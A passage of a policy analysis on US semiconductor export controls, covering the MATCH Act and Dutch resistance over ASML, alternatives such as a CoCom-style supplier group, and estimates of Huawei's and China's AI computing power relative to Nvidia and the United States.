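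Allied governments can add a machine to an export control list fairly easily, but they have much less power to control ordinary goods sent to a particular factory or help from an engineer. Allen and Goldston's survey of allied law found the same pattern. The MATCH Act requires both kinds of control, so an ally could match the equipment rules within 240 days and still miss the deadline because its parliament had not passed a law covering the rest.

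### The Dutch campaign

The Dutch government has fought the bill for months. In November it formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It told Politico that such US control over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far", and parliament backed ASML (The Hague Insider, *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act*, 2026).

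The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, then criticised extraterritorial measures during a visit to Beijing, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to the People's Daily article *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The newspaper belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, which has an interest in publicising disputes between the US and its allies, but the remarks match what Dutch ministers have said elsewhere. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also argued that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. Sjoerdsma planned to lobby against the bill in Washington on 9 and 10 December, just as it reached the Rules Committee.

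The Dutch object mainly to the US making decisions about Dutch exports. A Dutch minister was accountable to the Dutch parliament for each earlier restriction on ASML's sales. Under the MATCH Act, US officials could forbid a Dutch company from selling to a Chinese buyer, and Dutch voters would have no way to hold those officials accountable.

Supporters can reply that the United States is entitled to set conditions on the use of its own technology. The bill covers both a light source made in San Diego and a machine whose only American connection is an ordinary chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American tools. The argument is reasonable for the light source but much less convincing for the machine.

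The Dutch also have reason to doubt that the United States would give up sales of its own. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in the same year that Congress asked allies to stop selling and servicing older lithography machines there. Members of Congress who support the MATCH Act can fairly answer that they want to restrict Nvidia's sales too, through the AI Overwatch Act.

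### The sponsors' case and ASML's losses

The sponsors mainly argue that the bill would stop allied companies from making the sales that US controls block American companies from making. FDD Action (2026), a group linked to the think tank FDD, writes that the bill "closes the allied gap". The Vandenberg Coalition's *PRIMER* (2026) argues similarly but describes the gap as allies buying American technology and reselling it to China. Allied companies' sales of their own machines are a much bigger issue. The House China committee presents the bill as diplomacy backed by deadlines, according to LatestLY.

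The argument about backfilling is reasonable for etching and deposition tools, where Japanese and American companies compete. Sales figures since 2022 show little sign of backfilling even for these tools, but allied companies could take more sales from American companies in future, especially at factories where only American companies are barred from selling.

The better argument for restricting immersion lithography is that a ban would reduce China's supply of the machines, whether or not American companies gained anything. No American company makes them, so backfilling can't justify the restrictions.

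The bill's wording suggests that commercial interests matter as well. In the committee version, officials may not extend the deadline in a way that harms American companies' technology leadership over allied competitors. Under another clause, the act does not direct officials to adopt controls that allies do not match. American toolmakers have wanted such protection since 2022, but these clauses also make it easier for Dutch ministers to present the bill as industrial policy.

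IO+ reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. That is nearly all the business ASML expects in China this year, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. The equipment control does not automatically cover dry DUV machines going to older factories, and foreign-owned plants are exempt. ASML could also sell some of the blocked machines to other customers, since demand for AI chips is strong.

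However, the loss could recur every year. Zhang reports that ASML's chief executive, Fouquet, expects new Chinese factories to support demand in 2027 and beyond. ASML publicly opposed the bill on 9 December, warning of knock-on effects throughout the chip industry (Boero 2026, *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act et s'inquiète des restrictions*). The Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron could also lose sales.

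### Pax Silica

The US State Department already runs Pax Silica, a voluntary group for allied cooperation on chips and AI. It launched the group in December 2025 with a declaration that Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia also signed. The Netherlands attended the first summit without signing, and Taiwan contributed as a guest. The UAE, Qatar and India joined in early 2026.

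The declaration covers the whole AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Members say they want to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers and protect sensitive technology. They have not agreed to a common list of controlled equipment, a deadline or a penalty, so a member can keep selling to China without breaking any promise.

Pax Silica therefore can't replace the MATCH Act as an export control. It could, however, weaken China's ability to punish countries that align with US controls, which the act doesn't address. If members built mines and refineries outside China and shared scarce minerals in an emergency, a Chinese export ban would hurt them less. But these projects take years. Japan was a founding member, and it still lost most of its yttrium supply from China in 2026.

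### A new agreement among supplier states

Another alternative is for a small group of countries to agree on binding controls, as in the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Through CoCom, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994.

CoCom operated without a treaty. Its members agreed on lists of controlled goods at private meetings in Paris, then applied the lists through their own national laws. Any member could veto a change to the lists or another member's request to sell a listed item. Members of Wassenaar, which replaced CoCom, cannot veto each other's sales.

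A modern version could begin with the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. These six governments could update a list faster than Wassenaar's 42 members, and Russia would have no vote. The agreement would probably give South Korea the multilateral basis mentioned in its law. An informal committee would suit Taiwan better than a treaty, because most countries do not recognise Taiwan as a state.

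In return, the United States would have to accept limits on its own policy. The Netherlands could veto a new control, and Washington might need its partners' consent before trading away an existing one in talks with Beijing. That consent requirement would be a major attraction for the allies.

CoCom's controls on China tested whether such a group can be stricter than its members want to be. In 1952, during the Korean War, the members agreed to deny China about 200 kinds of goods that they still allowed the Soviet Union to buy, including trucks and locomotives. Congress had already passed the Battle Act of 1951, which required the United States to end aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the communist bloc, unless the president granted an exception.

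The stricter controls on China lasted less than five years. The fighting in Korea ended in 1953, and British companies wanted to trade. British officials also pointed out that China could get the same goods through the Soviet Union. In May 1957 Britain dropped the extra restrictions, and most other members soon followed. American presidents had repeatedly granted European allies exceptions under the Battle Act, and the United States did not punish Britain. It kept its own near-total embargo on China until 1971.

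CoCom's main list survived for more than four decades, probably because its members shared a fear of the Soviet military. The extra controls on China collapsed when only the United States still strongly wanted them. A new committee could therefore help existing agreement among allies last longer, but it would be unlikely to win over a reluctant government.

Many countries could sell China a truck in 1957, so one defection made everyone else's restraint pointless. Controls on lithography machines, by contrast, depend almost entirely on the Netherlands and Japan. A new group would have fewer possible defectors, but losing one would do more damage.

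### Would the threat be enough?

The MATCH Act would work best if allies changed their rules before the deadline, so that the United States never had to act. A simple calculation shows why that is difficult.

Suppose an ally that aligns loses sales worth L and suffers additional Chinese retaliation worth R. If it refuses, there is a probability p that the United States carries out its threat. The ally then loses the same sales, plus something worth S for losing control over its own licensing. Aligning costs less only if

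L + R < p(L + S), or p > (L + R) ÷ (L + S).

With made-up values of 9 for L, 1 for R and 3 for S, p must be above 10 ÷ 12, or about 83 per cent. If R is larger than S, even a threat that is certain to be carried out fails, because the ally would rather let Washington impose the control and take the blame. South Korea has benefited from a similar arrangement with HBM.

The threat is weak because the sales it would block are mostly ones the ally would also lose by complying. American pressure was more effective on ASML's older immersion machines, where the US licence requirement was already in force and the Netherlands could regain the power to decide on licences by adopting a matching requirement. That case is evidence that an American control can lead an ally to align its own controls once the American one is in force.

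There is also some evidence that threats can work without being carried out. Malaysia introduced its export permits for AI chips soon after news of a planned American rule, long before any such rule appeared. But the permits cost Malaysia very little, whereas the MATCH Act would cost the Netherlands billions of euros.

Dutch ministers are openly trying to reduce the chance that the US enforces the MATCH Act. Sjoerdsma told parliament that if the act passed, "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it". ASML's head of geopolitical affairs, Sebastian Reyn, told Dutch members of parliament on 9 December that it was uncertain whether the Trump administration would carry out the act, according to Nieuws.nl's *ASML en de Match Act* (2026).

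The MATCH Act would require officials to act, but an administration might not enforce it. Trump declined for about a year to enforce a 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban, and BIS declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. An administration that wanted to avoid a dispute could also certify that an ally's controls had "the same practical effect" as US controls. If the final law allows confidential certifications, outsiders would struggle to check them.

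China can also lower p by bargaining directly with Washington, as it did over the affiliates rule in 2025. In July it denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). If the MATCH Act were signed in December 2026, its 240-day deadline would fall in August 2027, giving Beijing plenty of time to bargain.

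## China's chip production and its total computing power

Every control described so far is meant to leave China with less AI computing power than it would otherwise have. China also makes chips, so the controls' effect depends partly on how fast Chinese companies can replace what foreign governments withhold. Their output is growing quickly, but in 2026 it is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, and much of it relies on foreign memory and chipmaking machines.

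### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, up from 800,000 in 2025. Chips differ greatly in speed, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range. Nvidia ships about four times as many chips, and on average each is nearly seven times as fast.

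Epoch AI built its estimate from the memory Huawei can get, which is still the main limit on its production.

| Chip | Units | H100-equivalents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | about 380,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | about 340,000 | Stockpiled Korean HBM and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | about 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | about 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

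The third column multiplies the units by each chip's speed, which is about half an H100's for both 950 models and four-fifths for the 910C. Chips with foreign HBM account for about 43 per cent of the computing power, and those with Chinese HBM for only 14 per cent.

The 950PR avoids the shortage by not using HBM. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a request, when the chip processes the whole prompt at once. That stage requires far more calculation per byte read from memory than generating the answer does, so slow memory delays it less. Huawei can save its HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

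Prices also suggest that Huawei is limited by supply rather than demand. *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (Reuters, 2026) reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier. Chinese companies were buying HBM on the grey market at several times the price paid elsewhere. Epoch AI had assumed that a 950DT cost $20,000, and at that price Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much calculation per dollar. At the price Reuters reported, the B300 does about 6.3 times as much.

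### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, projects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. It takes about five months to turn a new memory wafer into a finished AI chip, so much of the 2026 expansion won't reach Huawei until 2027.

Each 950DT uses four stacks, so the 240,000 chips with Chinese memory contain 960,000 stacks. This total fits SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2 million Chinese stacks in 2026 better than the 7 million that Grunewald and Akula expected. Even Epoch AI's figure may be too high, because *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

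Equipment is the most important foreign input here, and some of it is Japanese. An HBM maker has to etch thousands of vertical holes through each memory chip, fill them with metal and grind the wafer very thin. According to Epoch AI, export controls cover Lam Research's machines for etching these holes but not Tokyo Electron's. Grinding machines, of which Japan's Disco is a leading supplier, face only limited restrictions. Japan could therefore slow CXMT's expansion by controlling equipment its companies can now sell.

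More Chinese memory would not be enough to catch Nvidia. With Chinese HBM alone, the gap in 2026 comes from Nvidia having 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 197.

For 2028, Epoch AI expects factors of 11 and 9, which multiply to about 99, so Huawei's output would be about 1 per cent of Nvidia's. China would have closed most of the gap in memory, but the gap in computing power would only have halved because Nvidia's chips would have improved so much. Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's share, but only to about 11 per cent even if Huawei used ten times as much of it as Chinese-made HBM.

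### SMIC's capacity and yield

Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips differ by a factor of two or more. Patel and colleagues forecast 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, and 60,000 in 2026. Nikkei's sources, cited by TrendForce, put China's output of such chips at fewer than 20,000 wafers a month in February 2026. UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for all Chinese production at 28 nanometres and below, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. The UBS range includes much older processes, so it supports the lower figure from Nikkei's sources.

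The disagreement matters less than it seems for Huawei's output this year. Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each with two dies of about 400 square millimetres. Roughly 140 such dies fit on a wafer. If 35 per cent of them work, a wafer yields about 50 good dies, and Huawei needs

2,140,000 ÷ 50 ≈ 43,000 wafers a year,

or about 3,600 a month. SMIC also makes phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but even 20,000 wafers a month should leave room for this.

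The 35 per cent is an assumption based on Epoch AI's example of a phone processor with an area of 137 square millimetres and a yield of 70 per cent. If defects are spread evenly, yield falls exponentially with area:

0.70^(400/137) ≈ 0.35, and 0.70^(665/137) ≈ 0.18.

The second result is for a die the same size as those in the 910C, many of which reportedly came from TSMC. Huawei expected to rely much more on SMIC for the 950, and it probably chose smaller dies so that more of them would work. By the H100 measure, the 950 is slower than the chip it replaces, an effect of losing access to TSMC.

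SMIC also makes chips slowly. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from starting the wafer to packaging the chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Engineers at SMIC therefore wait much longer to see how a process change affects finished chips, which probably slows improvements in yield.

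Lithography limits SMIC more than any other foreign input. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

SMIC also needs help to keep its existing machines running. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in Chinese factories, and some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without them. But most of these engineers are Chinese and could go to work for the factories. Parts would be harder to replace, although the Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources for ASML's DUV machines.

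### Other Chinese chip designers

Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the computing power that Chinese designers have sold, according to figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Alibaba's chip unit has sold about 470,000 chips, Baidu's about 200,000 and Cambricon about 170,000, but most of these chips are much slower than Huawei's.

Cambricon wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Its target can't simply be added to Huawei's, because the two companies compete for the same SMIC wafers and HBM.

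Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 per cent of the domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. This share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because it also rises when imports fall. If China imported no chips, its own companies would have 100 per cent of the market, however few they made.

### Stacked processors and European machines

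Huawei plans to make up for its lack of EUV machines by stacking processor dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers made with an older process can hold as many transistors per square millimetre as one layer made with a newer one. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans its first stacked Ascend AI chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack dies made with a much finer process.

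Stacking large dies is difficult because both dies in a stack have to work, and larger dies are more likely to have defects. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone example, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but only about 1 per cent of two-die stacks made from 800-square-millimetre AI dies would. Manufacturers can avoid some of this loss by testing dies before bonding them.

Leading suppliers of the bonding equipment include Besi in the Netherlands and EV Group in Austria, and Epoch AI lists their machines as not subject to export controls. China's share of Besi's sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. Besi doesn't publish how much of this equipment goes to Huawei's suppliers, and a lot of it may be for memory or ordinary chips. But if Huawei's plan begins to work, the US government is likely to ask the Netherlands and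 Austria for new controls. It would have to ask soon, because the Chinese company Naura presented its own bonding machine in March 2026.

### Subsidies, purchasing rules and stockpiles

China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. It added a second fund with 204 billion yuan in 2019 and a third fund with 344 billion yuan in 2024. Local governments also subsidise data centres, and *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) counts more than 30 cities developing them.

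The government also pushes companies to buy Chinese chips and equipment. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones if the building was less than 30 per cent complete. The following month, Reuters reported an unpublished rule that chipmakers adding capacity must buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. Officials relax this rule for advanced production lines, where suitable Chinese machines may not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that some provinces had cut electricity prices by up to half for data centres with Chinese chips.

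The rule on equipment probably matters more than the rule on chips. Huawei can already sell everything it makes, so extra orders do little to increase its output in 2026, but toolmakers still need the orders and the factory experience.

Officials have also pushed foundries to expand. Hua Hong, which used to make only older chips, has moved into advanced ones under pressure from central and regional authorities and with technical help from Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware. China aims to produce 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one or two years, according to a Nikkei report cited by TrendForce, and some of the report's sources mention another 500,000 by 2030. Subsidies can pay for the buildings, but meeting such a target also requires a very large number of immersion machines, which only ASML and Japan's Nikon make in quantity.

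Stockpiles have given Chinese companies time to build domestic supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stocks of Korean memory and TSMC dies in 2026. The ASML machines that Chinese foundries bought before the controls tightened will last longer.

### How much computing power does China have?

ChinaTalk estimated China's total in early 2026 by adding up the chips from each source.

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range | Method |
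|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates based on company accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | An earlier estimate for 2024 and a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Company reports and shipment estimates |
| Rented chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centres |
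| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

The simulations assign a range of plausible values to each unknown, draw values at random many thousands of times and record the results. The results can be no more reliable than those ranges. For example, the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

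The low and high ends of the range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the four low figures and the four high ones. The four estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, so if the separate ranges are right, the range for the total is probably too wide. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the computing power that Chinese models need and also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is reassuring, but both calculations involve so much guesswork that it may be luck.

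A reader of ChinaTalk pointed to an official Chinese speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is fairly close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without the rented chips.

Rented chips are the largest and least certain source of China's computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. These companies seem able to use distant chips for large-scale training, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data. The chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and the Chinese engineers who took hard drives to Malaysia had already found a way to get the data there. If ChinaTalk's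 median estimate is about right, the US rule on rented computing power could affect more of China's supply than any earlier control on chip sales, depending on how well Malaysia and its neighbours help to enforce it.

### China's share of the world total

Published estimates of China's share of global AI computing power range from about 5 to 15 per cent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5 per cent for the end of 2025, counting Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland companies bought openly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and Chinese production to give a figure of about 10 per cent since 2022, compared with 72 per cent for the United States.

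The estimates differ mostly because they count different chips. ChinaTalk uses a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents. Legal imports and Huawei's chips make up 5.8 per cent of that. The share rises to 9 per cent with smuggled chips and those of other Chinese designers, and to 14 per cent with rented chips as well.

China's own production is growing but may still be losing ground. The 904,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate were about 4.5 per cent of the world total. Huawei's 2026 output nearly doubles China's figure, but Nvidia's output more than doubles the world's:

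(0.904 + 0.88) ÷ (20 + 23) ≈ 4.1 per cent.

Including other manufacturers would probably lower the share further. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei makes in a year.

### What statistical studies have found

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls. Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues measured that effect for American suppliers in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report. They used data on supply relationships to find US companies whose Chinese customers had come under export controls, and compared them with other companies. The affected suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, and their profits and employment fell. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that the controls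 did not cover. The study found no sign that they replaced these customers with American or allied ones.

This is good evidence of a cost, but it covers US export controls on Chinese buyers in general and mostly dates from before the AI boom. In one quarter of 2025, by contrast, Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but its revenue from data-centre processors fell by only 1 per cent from the previous quarter and was 50 per cent higher than a year earlier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts the loss at $8 billion a quarter, which probably includes sales that Nvidia had expected to make.

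On innovation, *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares monthly patent applications across countries and technologies. In the fields affected by US–China disputes, American applications in China fell by 12 to 90 per cent relative to those from other foreign countries. Chinese applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to Chinese applications at the European and international patent offices. These comparisons help rule out a worldwide fall in patenting. But companies apply for patents where they expect to sell, so a Chinese company that has given up on the American market may file fewer patents there without inventing less. The study also covers many disputes besides chip controls.

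*Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that export controls harmed innovation. The study found that affected companies had higher research spending and more patents. This doesn't show that the controls made them more innovative, because strong demand for chips would have raised research budgets anyway. None of these studies separates the effect of Dutch or Japanese controls from that of American ones.

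### Do the controls hasten self-sufficiency?

An article in the policy journal American Affairs argues that without US export controls, Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools because they had to compete with the best foreign factories. In the article's account, the controls made foreign suppliers unreliable, so buying Chinese tools became a sensible precaution.

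Export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI expects that their complaints and fixes could improve Huawei's software. Nvidia's programming system similarly improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding its faults.

Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in chips long before 2022. *Introduction to AI chip making in China* (Grunewald and Phenicie, 2023) describes domestic AI chips as a national priority on which the government had already spent many billions of dollars. This is the usual reply to the claim that export controls caused China's push for self-sufficiency, but it only partly answers it. A government can have a policy for years without persuading companies to follow it, and the share of Chinese machines in front-end equipment purchases doubled between 2021 and 2025.

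How much export controls speed up Chinese toolmaking depends on how hard each tool is to copy. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition tools are at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and hard to produce in large enough numbers. Lithography machines are far harder to copy, and China still has no EUV machine in production. Controls probably sped up Chinese toolmaking, but mostly for products that Chinese companies were already close to mastering.

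China could become self-sufficient and still make far less computing power than Nvidia. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI assumes that China starts processing 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most about a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The price rises in 2026 make it hard to believe a Huawei executive's claim in August 2025, reported by Geopolitechs, that Chinese companies had largely overcome the US restrictions.

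Without controls, China could have bought more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. Huawei produces far less than Nvidia, but the article overstates the gap when it says that Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. By Epoch AI's figures, a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times Nvidia's output this year.

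### Why the gap in models is smaller than the gap in chips

China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in chips. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public in December. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months.

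The gap in total computing power can also be expressed in time. If the United States has 72 per cent of 20 million H100-equivalents, it has about 14.4 million, or 5.1 times ChinaTalk's figure for China. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. If the total grows at the same pace, China is

log₂(5.1) × 9 ≈ 21 months

behind. In the speed of its best chips, Huawei is three to four years behind Nvidia.

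China can have much less total computing power than the United States and still train models that are nearly as good. A Chinese company can concentrate its chips on one training run, while American companies divide theirs among several competing models and hundreds of millions of users. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by three quarters each year. A Chinese company that trained a model with half as much computing power as its American rival would then be only six months behind, even if China had a fifth as much in total. So the small gap in models doesn't prove that export controls have failed, though critics sometimes treat it as proof.

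Chinese companies have also adapted to the controls with better software and models that need less computing power, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes. They can learn from published American research and use the answers of American models as training data.

The chip gap may show up more clearly in how many people can use the models. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and weaker demand from Chinese businesses could explain part of the revenue gap, but a company short of chips also has to serve fewer customers or do less research.

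The small gap in models also does not show that China can manage without foreign chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. There are exceptions, such as the Chinese delivery company Meituan, which says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim. But Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of only 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

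The best Chinese models therefore probably depend heavily on Nvidia chips that companies bought legally, smuggled or rented. If governments in Southeast Asia enforce the new limits on renting, Chinese developers will have to rely more on Huawei, and the gap in models could widen. The effect would probably take a year or more to notice, because companies can keep using the chips they already have.
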